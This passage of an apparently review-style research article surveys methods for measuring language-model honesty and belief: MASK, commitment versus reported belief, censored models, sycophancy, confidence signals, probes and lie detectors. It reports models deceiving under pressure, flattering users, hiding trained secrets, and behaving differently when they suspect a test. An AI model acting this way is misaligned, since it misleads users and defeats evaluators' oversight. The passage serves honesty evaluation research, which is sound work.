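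*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 post, previews results for seven newer models that point to a similar split. Most had honesty scores on or below the downward trend that Ren and colleagues found. Two scored well above it and were also among the most accurate, which suggests that developers' training choices matter more than the amount of computing power. According to the post, the choice of judge can change the scores, and a widely used public version of the test had checked beliefs more strictly than the original. Small differences between scores from different laboratories may therefore reflect the procedure rather than the models.

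### How likely, and how firmly defended

MASK compares two conversations, whereas *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asks two questions about a single answer. Models rated how likely each of their answers was to be factually correct, and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The first rating is the reported belief and the second is the commitment. Both used ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. A sincere speaker should normally give similar ratings, but a liar may be ready to defend a claim without believing it.

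The main tests used three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The models answered ethical dilemmas, scenarios with conflicting motives from a benchmark called DeceptionBench, and 334 MASK items. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and answers without the ratings, and flagged the deceptive ones. These are the average ratings that Qwen gave to its deceptive answers on the dilemmas:

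| Instruction | Commitment | Reported belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer that appears honest | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| The same, and report the highest confidence you can justify | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The demand for high confidence nearly doubled Qwen's commitment rating, but its reported belief stayed near the bottom of the scale. That is encouraging for evaluators, because at least one kind of pressure changed one rating and not the other. It is still an easy case, since a model that has just read an instruction to give a false answer can infer from the instruction alone that its answer is probably false.

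Unrequested deception is a harder test. DeceptionBench and MASK put models under pressure without always telling them to say anything false. Asad and colleagues compared answers flagged as deceptive with unflagged answers from Qwen and GLM in eight combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. In all eight, average commitment was 0.03 to 0.31 above reported belief for the flagged answers and up to 0.17 below it for the others. GPT-OSS-20B produced too few unrequested deceptions for a precise comparison.

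Low reported belief also helped detect deceptive answers, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the data included instructed deception and up to 0.89 when the deception was not requested. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because the data mixes answers from prompts that requested falsehoods with answers from prompts that did not, so the ratings may partly reflect which prompt the model received. Performance on unrequested deception also varied. For GLM, the AUROC was 0.72 on DeceptionBench and 0.83 on MASK.

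Commitment was a weaker signal, with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen on DeceptionBench. Evaluators should therefore ask whether an answer is true rather than whether the model would stand by it. Commitment may still influence readers. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of cases. After Asad and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer unethical options in other dilemmas, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 under neutral instructions, while its reported belief barely changed.

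Some models trained to give false answers also reported high belief in them, so a high rating does not show that an answer is true or sincere.

### Judging the same answer in a fresh context

A low rating might come from the conversation and not from the model's view of the facts. If the instructions tell the model to play a dishonest salesman, for example, a low rating could be part of the role. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed the same model the original question and the finished answer in a new conversation, without the instructions or the earlier ratings, and asked again how likely the answer was to be correct.

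Qwen and GLM rated deceptive answers that no one had requested between 0.16 and 0.56 on average, and non-deceptive answers between 0.77 and 0.81. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B still rated the false answers they had been instructed to give to the dilemmas at about 0.05. On the other two benchmarks, ratings of instructed falsehoods usually rose once the instruction was gone, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

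This rules out the explanation that low ratings depend entirely on the original instructions or role. They do depend partly on the instructions, since removing those raised many of the ratings. The check also can't show what the model believed while it was writing, because the new conversation includes the finished answer, and a weak argument or an implausible detail might lower the rating by itself. The rater is also the same model, so it still has any motives it acquired in training.

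Models can sometimes identify a falsehood that their training led them to produce. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Chinese models from the Qwen3 family that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they contain the correct information. The researchers did not train these models to lie, so the case is closer to ordinary use than experiments in which researchers do.

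Casademunt and colleagues used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked with another uncensored model. They had the two censored models judge whether their own answers were accurate, presenting the answers as another model's work. Both did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, so most of the remaining errors probably came from limited ability or ambiguous answers rather than censorship.

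Asking the models directly whether their last answer was inaccurate in any way gave less consistent results. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, identified many of its false answers but also reported more errors it had not made. The smaller model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An admission is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it can depend more on how an evaluator asks than on whether the model has the correct information. The test also excluded answers that received conflicting scores on different accuracy measures, so performance on borderline answers could be worse.

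### Recording beliefs before the pressure arrives

In a long conversation, an evaluator can get the model's answer before the user applies any pressure. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this with five of Google's Gemini models. After finishing a piece of work and before reading the user's reply, the model privately lists its main claims, its confidence in each, and usually the checks that support them.

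The model also follows a rule for using the list. If it gets a vague complaint about a claim it rated at 50% or higher, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a check. For claims it rated below 50%, it asks for clarification or makes the correction.

In one experiment, models judged whether computer code met each of its requirements, and then received a complaint that named no failing test. They changed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements that the code met when they had no recorded list, and on 0.02% (1 of 6,130) when they had one. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by roughly the same amount whether or not the code was right, so the drop didn't help identify faulty code. The drop also doesn't show that the models wished to please, since a model that treated every complaint as weak evidence would lower its confidence in both cases too.

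Neither the list nor the rule worked well by itself in that experiment, so recording alone can't explain the improvement. A second experiment isolated the effect of timing. The five models each reviewed 15 good reports that received a mistaken complaint and 5 flawed ones that received a valid correction.

| Procedure | Good reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
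| List written after the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
| List written before the complaint | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

The second and third rows use the same list and the same rule. Compared with having no list, 7 fewer reports were spoiled when the list was recorded after the complaint, and 32 fewer when it was recorded beforehand. The late list achieved less than a quarter of the early list's improvement in the share of reports that were sound after the review. Bui's explanation is that a model that has already read an objection writes a weaker record that agrees with the critic. For an evaluator, asking a model afterwards what it thought before the user spoke is therefore a poor substitute for asking it at the time.

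The less capable models got almost all the benefit on these reports. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five, spoiled none of its 15 good reports when it had no list and one when it had a list.

A method that protects correct work might also make a model reject valid corrections. Bui tested this on 476 difficult academic questions, where half of the users' hints challenged a correct answer and half pointed out a real mistake. Telling the models more forcefully to stand firm made them resist more of the mistaken hints but also reject more of the valid ones. With recorded claims, the models balanced resisting mistaken hints and accepting valid ones at least as well as they did with the best of these instructions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, recorded claims raised the average of the two success rates to 79.0%, from 71.6% without special instructions.

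The first answer can still be wrong. In a test on financial analysis, smaller models often began with a mistaken calculation, and sticking to it made them less accurate after a helpful hint. In longer coding sessions, a user's mistaken complaint sometimes ended up in a later list as if the model had verified it. The users in these experiments were simulated, and most of their mistaken complaints were brief. An articulate person making a plausible but wrong argument would be a harder test.

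To apply the same idea to a forecast, an evaluator would ask the model for the start-up's chance of success before the founder says how confident they are. If the model first gives 60% and later tells the founder 80%, its answer has risen by 0.98 in log-odds. The evaluator would still have to subtract any change that the founder's remarks justified. The early figure may also be biased, because a model can often infer from the first message what a founder hopes to hear.

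### When the neutral answer is biased too

All of these methods treat one of the model's reports as a standard for judging another, so a motive that affects both cancels out:

neutral answer = belief + shared motive

pressured answer = belief + shared motive + added motive

Suppose a model's belief about a start-up is 60%, but training has made it add 0.98 to the log-odds for every new company. Its answer in the neutral conversation is then 80%. The founder's pressure adds another 0.81, which raises the answer to 90%. The evaluator would infer a belief of 80% and a lean of 0.81, when the belief is actually 60% and the total lean is 1.79.

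Repeating the neutral question would not reveal the mistake, and related questions help only if the motive doesn't affect their answers. The evaluator might ask how many of a hundred similar companies will fail, but a model that favors start-ups in general would probably understate that number too.

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie. By this definition, an answer that the model also gives consistently under neutral questioning cannot be a lie. This is workable for a benchmark, but narrow. A definition based on all of a model's answers and choices would allow for a model that consistently gives an answer it does not believe.

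If a censored model gave the same false account of a protest in every neutral conversation, MASK's procedure would record a mistaken belief, and if the model occasionally told the truth, it would record no belief at all. Neither result counts as a lie, even though Casademunt and colleagues found that the censored models could usually tell that such answers were false. They could establish this because they had a list of facts to compare the answers with, but no such list exists for a start-up's future.

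A model's answers in both conversations could also be affected if it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post from November, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figures for three slightly older Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about which way this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that was candid whenever it suspected a test could give matching answers with and without pressure, and score perfectly on honesty, while still telling real founders what they wanted to hear.

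## Spoken confidence, token probabilities and internal states

The tests so far all compared things that models wrote. An evaluator with access to more than the text can also examine how a model produced an answer, which might reveal a belief the model didn't state. The evaluator can then compare three measures that often disagree: the confidence the model states, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, and a reading taken from its internal calculations.

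### Three signals for one answer

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a one-word answer on whether a start-up will succeed, and the model writes "yes". The evaluator then asks how likely that answer is to be correct, and the model writes "80%", which is its verbal confidence.

A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "yes" had a probability of 95%, the model would write "yes" in that position 95% of the time, but that is not necessarily the probability it assigns to the company succeeding. Token probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds between options by a fixed number, the temperature, fitted on other questions with known answers. A temperature of 4 turns a 99% preference for one of two options into 76%.

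Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a fitted weight and add up the results.

| Signal | What the evaluator records | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | A number or phrase from the model | Ordinary conversation |
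| Token probability | The probability of the answer's token | A service that returns token probabilities, or the model's weights |
| Activation reading | A probe's output | The weights, or help from the developer |

Many commercial models provide only verbal confidence. Mason and Anand (2026) note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that early services often supplied token probabilities but recent reasoning models often don't.

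### Predicting what a model will stand by

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether verbal confidence is really an estimate of correctness. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question, usually by choosing from a list of options.
2. In a separate request, it rated how likely its answer was to be correct, using either ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100.
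3. It saw the question and its answer again, and chose either to commit the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain.

The model did not know about the third step when it gave its rating. Kumaran then measured how well each signal predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness, and defined the difference as the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

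When Google's Gemma 4 answered the factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark, its labelled ratings predicted fairly well which answers it would keep (AUROC 0.796), but were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.533).

These are the gaps for four models that answered without reasoning first, each on two sets of questions:

| Signal | Range of gaps | Median gap |
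|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, ten labels | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Verbal confidence, 0–100 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, after temperature scaling | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.02 |

The median for the 0–100 scale leaves out one case in which more than 98% of Gemma 4's answers were 100. Token probabilities had noticeable gaps in two cases (0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o, both on SimpleQA), and the gaps in the other six cases were within 0.06 of zero. Token probabilities also predicted correctness better than the labelled ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

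The prompt for the decision urged the model to be careful. A neutral version cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but left the pattern of gaps much the same.

Four reasoning models showed a similar gap in verbal confidence, which was positive in 15 of 16 cases with a median of 0.16. But token probabilities are a poor standard of comparison for such models. A reasoning model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the final token has a probability close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Kumaran tried to avoid this by usually measuring the probability shortly before the reasoning ended. Even so, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases with both measures.

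### Could a simple threshold explain the gap?

A decision–truth gap can appear even if a model's ratings are honest and perfectly calibrated. For example, a model might rate 50 answers at 80% and another 50 at 60%, and commit to every answer rated above 70%. Of the answers rated 80%, 40 are correct, and of those rated 60%, 30 are correct. The ratings predict the decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their AUROC for correctness is only 0.62. The gap of 0.38 is larger than any in the table. It arises because the rating fully determines the model's decision, while answers with the same rating can be right or wrong.

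Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities predict. For example, if answers with a token probability of 70% typically get a rating of 75%, such an answer has a residual of +15 points when rated 90% and −15 when rated 60%. Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy measure of the evidence for an answer, this residual should be pure noise and predict neither correctness nor the decision.

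The table shows the median AUROCs for the labelled ratings, along with the reverse test, which removes the shared part from token probabilities instead:

| What remains | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence without the shared part | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability without the shared part | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The leftover part of verbal confidence still predicted the decision in all eight cases, though only slightly for GPT-4o on SimpleQA (0.54). It barely predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of truth.

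The test does not quite establish this, because an honest misjudgement could produce the same residual. Suppose two answers have equally strong evidence, but the model misjudges them and estimates 80% for one and 50% for the other. It reports both estimates faithfully, commits to the first answer and abstains from the second. The residual then predicts both decisions but not correctness. Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. In the threshold account as Kumaran describes it, the model decides by comparing the rating itself with a threshold, so the noise affects both.

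Kumaran also points out that the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several cases, so higher leftover confidence went with more errors. This may also be a statistical artifact. When nearly all of a model's ratings are at the top of the scale, subtracting the part predicted from token probabilities leaves mostly the token probabilities with their sign reversed. This seems to have happened when Gemma 4 kept answering 100, where the residual's AUROC was 0.215. Milder bunching might have lowered the other scores.

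Despite these objections, it still matters to evaluators that something other than the evidence reflected in token probabilities raises and lowers a model's stated confidence. That influence also affects which answers the model keeps, and it doesn't help the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Reading and changing the internal state

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than a prediction that combined both kinds of verbal rating and the token probabilities. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. Before the model had chosen an answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision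 appeared only with the answer.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 partly reflects what information activations can contain. The model always chooses its most probable response, so its activations may largely determine its decision. But they can't show whether an answer is correct if the model has no information about that.

Kumaran tested for cause and effect using steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes. The pattern was the average difference in activations between highly rated and poorly rated answers, minus the part it shared with a similar pattern for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only 15% of the time without steering.

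An earlier experiment produced much larger changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested Gemma 3 on questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, it abstained 28.2% of the time. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, when it answered many more questions.

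This shows that the pattern controls abstention, but the pattern may not represent a belief about correctness. The researchers built it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. Adding the pattern could therefore discourage abstention directly. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, but that measure includes the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome. The later experiment on Gemma 4 is less open to this objection because its pattern came from ratings the model gave before it could abstain.

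The March study also found that verbal confidence and token probabilities each helped to predict abstention in all four models, even though verbal confidence predicted correctness less well. When told to abstain below a stated confidence level, models abstained more as the level rose, a clearer response than Wang and colleagues got by stating penalties. But the models didn't follow the rule exactly. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o abstained about half the time even when its token-based confidence was 80%. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing abstention as asking an expert model for advice.

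### Is readiness to commit a side motive?

Kumaran did not vary the consequences of the rating, and the prompt requesting it did not mention a user or a later decision. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence of a side motive.

It is less clear whether readiness to commit is separate from belief. If belief is whatever best explains a model's answers and choices, then a hidden quantity that predicts both the rating and the later decision is a good candidate for belief, even if it matches the truth poorly. On that view, the models had beliefs about their own answers, and those beliefs were often wrong. Readiness to commit would be separate from belief if a model could commit firmly to an answer that it rated as unlikely to be true. Asad and colleagues found such a gap in deceptive answers by asking about both commitment and likelihood of truth, but Kumaran asked only about correctness.

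An evaluator could separate these possibilities by changing the penalty for a mistake before asking for the rating. If the stated probability fell as the penalty rose, the rating would partly reflect readiness to commit, a wish to avoid the penalty, or both. Kumaran's cautious and neutral prompts could not test this because the models gave their ratings before seeing them.

For now, it seems best to treat a model's readiness to commit to an answer as a different quantity from its probability of being correct, rather than as a side motive. Training could still have put a motive behind it. Kumaran suggests that training may have rewarded expressions of confidence for their effect on style and caution, without tying them closely to correctness. Either way, a founder faces the same risk, because "I'm 80% sure" may mean little more than that the model would give the same answer again.

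### High confidence in false answers

Models sometimes state more confidence in false answers than in correct ones. Mason and Anand tested small models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) on questions that included made-up syndromes and conference talks that never took place. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for accuracy. At 0.28, the false answer received the higher confidence in about 72% of pairs of one correct and one false answer. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions.

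Someone who knows that a confidence signal is inverted can still use it, since reading low confidence as a good sign would turn a score of 0.28 into 0.72. But the same rule would have worsened the scores of most of Kumaran's models, whose ratings were usually slightly better than chance. The difference may arise because every multiple-choice question in Kumaran's experiment had a correct option, whereas Mason and Anand deliberately included questions that invited made-up answers. Mason and Anand's paper also gives little detail about this test beyond the range of scores.

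Mason and Anand got better results from entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. Using entropy to choose which 30% of answers to check, and replacing any made-up answers found, raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Checking the longest answers instead raised it to 87.6%, so most of the gain did not require access to token probabilities.

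Token probabilities measure how predictable text is, and false text can be very predictable. For example, entropy failed to identify invented citations, which had lower entropy than real ones. A model can easily produce a typical surname and year, whereas the details of a real paper are harder to predict.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) looked at models' confidence when a user makes a false claim. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model attempted a proof without noticing the flaw. GPT-5 did this on 28.5% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 70.1%.

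In a separate analysis, five models also stated their confidence in each solution:

| Model | Stated confidence when sycophantic |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-4B | Higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, o4-mini | Lower |
| GPT-OSS-120B | About the same |

The best AUROC for detecting sycophantic answers was 0.75. Treating high confidence as a sign of sycophancy would do better than chance with the Qwen models and worse than chance with DeepSeek-V3.1. Most models were more sycophantic on problems whose original versions they couldn't solve, so we would expect a model whose confidence tracked its ability to be less confident in its sycophantic answers.

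Qwen3-4B stated more confidence in its sycophantic proofs than in its other answers, but its token probabilities indicated slightly more confidence in the other answers. The difference in token probabilities was too small to be of much use, though it does show that the two measures of confidence can differ in direction.

It is uncertain whether the models believed the false statements. Petrov and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to prove the opposite of each one, and it tried in 97.7% of cases. They take this as evidence that the user's framing determined the answer. But because the model would usually try to prove either side, its attempts don't show which one it believed. Asking it neutrally whether each statement was true would have been more informative.

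### Probes for truth and deception

The choice of training examples matters a great deal when researchers train probes to detect falsehoods. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. Researchers trained some on true and false statements, for example about cities, and others on the replies of models instructed to answer truthfully or untruthfully.

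Telling a model to lie is a convenient way to produce lies for training a probe, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that made no claim, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones. When the model wrote its own responses in a game, these probes did not consistently rank its lies above its honest statements.

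*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on lies a model told without instruction detected instructed lies almost perfectly. Probes trained on instructed lies did less well on spontaneous ones, and when they also had to identify the type of deception, they did no better than chance. An evaluator worried about unrequested flattery would therefore want training examples of unrequested flattery, which are harder to collect and label.

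Lies that come from training are harder to detect than prompted lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models they had prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Two activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained models, the medians fell to 0.65 for the better probe and to 0.52 and 0.50 for the other two detectors.

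It can be hard to tell whether a trained model is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models from earlier research and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Cooney and colleagues' own models did show their hidden beliefs in other tasks. One that had learned to treat every user as a woman used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. If belief is defined by a model's answers and choices, this is the kind of evidence needed to show that the model holds one.

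A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours this method, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. More generally, researchers can only test a detector on lies they already have some way of recognising.

The poor results may be due more to those particular probes than to a lack of information in the activations. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports highly effective detection in Cooney and colleagues' setting with probes that combine activations from many layers and positions and are trained on a wider range of falsehoods. This is more encouraging for audits of known secrets than for forecasts, because nobody can label forecasts as lies in advance.

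### How training shapes token probabilities and probes

Training acts directly on token probabilities, so they can reflect motives other than a model's beliefs. Suppose a model would give "yes" a probability of 60% when a founder asks about a start-up. If preference training then adds 0.98 to the log-odds of agreeable answers, that probability rises to 80%. The side motive, pleasing the founder, affects the token probability before the model states any confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on trivia would not remove this effect, because trivia questions don't involve a founder to please.

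Training can also break a useful link between token probabilities and correctness. Mason and Anand note that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions may write "I don't know" with very low entropy, so its entropy looks the same as that of a confidently stated fact. They argue that ordinary training can't easily change entropy without affecting correctness, but leave open whether training aimed at entropy could.

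A probe's output depends on how both the model and the probe were trained. Preference training may change the model's activations so that it produces the same internal pattern for "true" and for "what this user wants to hear". The probe learns whatever best separates the labels it receives. If those labels come from human judgements, it may learn to predict the judgements, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of a model that checks computer code.

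Using real outcomes as labels creates a different problem. An evaluator could train a probe on a thousand start-ups with known outcomes, and it might forecast success better than the model's own answers do. But it could do so using information that the model has learned but never uses in any answer or choice. The probe's forecast would then not be the model's belief, even though it would be valuable to an investor.

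Comparing the signals under different conditions is more promising than relying on any one of them. Suppose the model gives a founder a probability of 80% and an uninvolved investor 60%, while a probe trained on neutral questions gives 60% in both conversations. That would be evidence that the founder's presence changed the report and not the belief. If the probe also rose to 80%, the belief might have changed, or the probe might be responding to the founder. The evaluator could check for this using a question with a known answer, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from the urn described earlier. If the probe gives a higher figure when the founder hopes for red, it is not measuring belief alone.

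## Inferring one belief from many answers

An evaluator who can't see inside a model can still ask it many questions about the same case. If the model believes a start-up has a 60% chance of success, it should say roughly 60%, accept a bet worth taking if the chance is above 33%, and refuse one worth taking only if the chance is above 75%. One number should predict all three answers. Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a statistical test.

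### Sixteen questions about one case

They questioned nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, about 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical profile
- whether a particular player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what another player could see
- whether the average response in a social science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other

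For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions with stated stakes, in three forms and at four levels. At one level, the forms were:

| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
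| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

The right decision is the same in all three. The bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The other levels were equivalent to thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

### Fitting the hidden belief

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z, the model's degree of belief. For each decision prompt,

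log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

Each prompt has its own a and b, which stay the same for every case. Because b must be positive, a higher z always makes acting more likely. With a = −2.54 and b = 3, a model would act 21% of the time when z is 60% and 83% of the time when z is 80%. The decision threshold is the z at which the model acts half the time. Its log-odds are −a/b, which is 0.85 here, so the threshold is 70%.

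The model's stated probabilities vary around z and average out to it, so z is on the same scale as they are. These restrictions are necessary because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rules connecting the number to the answers were flexible enough.

Nobody observes z, so the fitting procedure averages over its possible values and finds the settings that make the recorded answers most probable. The evaluator holds out about a fifth of the cases from the fitting and, for each one, infers z from some answers and predicts the rest. Suppose z is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. The model would act on the prompt above 21% of the time if z were 60% and 83% of the time if z were 80%. If it does act, Bayes' rule raises the chance that z is 80% from one half to about four-fifths. Further answers narrow the estimate. The method resembles inferring hidden types of trader from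 prices, except that the evaluator can choose the questions.

### How well one number predicts

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two levels, was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both measures were much lower for weaker models.

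Smolin and Wilder also fitted the rule to two forms of decision and used it to predict answers for the third. They did the same with the three domains. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. A weak model's answers may still follow a hidden belief, but an evaluator has to learn separately how answers to each kind of question reflect it.

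For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If the other answers together had a concordance index of 0.90, the stated probability would have one of at least 0.86. This is encouraging for evaluators who can ask only one question. But like AUROC, the measure depends only on ranking, so it would not detect a constant lean toward higher or lower probabilities.

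Yamin and colleagues found a similar difference between models in their medical tests. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

Smolin and Wilder then let z consist of two numbers, so that answers could depend on a second influence as well as a belief. Predictions barely changed in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is evidence against a second influence that varies from case to case, but it is little evidence about a constant one, because a general reluctance to bet would only change the value of a for the betting prompts.

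### Saying 60% and refusing the bet

Suppose a model says that a start-up has a 60% chance of success but refuses an even bet, which wins 1 point if the company succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The bet breaks even at 50%, and at 60% it gains 0.2 points on average. A single refusal doesn't show whether the model is incoherent. The evaluator needs to offer the same bet on many companies, and might find one of these patterns:

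| Stated chance of success | Model A accepts | Model B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 45% |
| 60% | 21% | 40% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 45% |

Model B is incoherent, since its stated probabilities hardly predict its bets. Model A's choices are easy to predict, but its threshold is shifted, so it usually takes even bets only when it states a probability above 70%. Real models can behave somewhat like A. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined contracts quite consistently based on whether their stated chance of success passed a threshold.

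Model A might be cautious about losses, or its stated probabilities might be too high. If the log-odds of every probability it states are 0.85 higher than those of its belief, it believes 39% when it says 60%, and is right to refuse. Both explanations produce the same column in the table. Presenting the decision in other forms can help separate them, because inflated numbers would raise the apparent threshold on every form, whereas caution about betting would raise it only on bets. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, whose thresholds were also closest to the instructions.

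The same ambiguity affects attempts to work out what a model values. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how heavily models weighed missed diagnoses against false alarms. One choice can fit many combinations of belief and cost, so the paper used the model's stated probability as a stand-in for its belief. An evaluator who did this with Model A would conclude that it counts a loss 2.3 times as heavily as an equal gain (0.7/0.3), even if the real cause were inflated probabilities. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, because all the models tested struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions. They also struggled to adopt costs that a user specified.

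Evaluators can remove much of the ambiguity by using questions with known probabilities. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models data that implied an exact probability and told them the penalty for each mistake. This separated losses caused by a wrong stated probability from losses caused by a choice that didn't follow from the stated probability. On the hardest version, the losses of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came mainly from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made poor choices even on the simplest versions. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the action that followed from it only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of the mismatches between its stated probabilities and its choices were probably ordinary mistakes in applying the penalties.

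A model sometimes makes a better choice than its stated probability would justify. Suppose the data imply a 70% chance that action is needed, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so acting makes sense only above 50%. The model reports 40% but acts anyway. Sun and colleagues note that such a model may be basing its decision on a different belief from the one it reports.

A model's stated probability and its bet can also disagree because the model reached different beliefs in two conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several answers after each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for roughly half of the variation in the stated probability for a case. Evaluators should therefore ask for the probability and the bet after the same piece of reasoning, in separate copies of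 the conversation so that neither answer influences the other.

### Images that change choices more than probabilities

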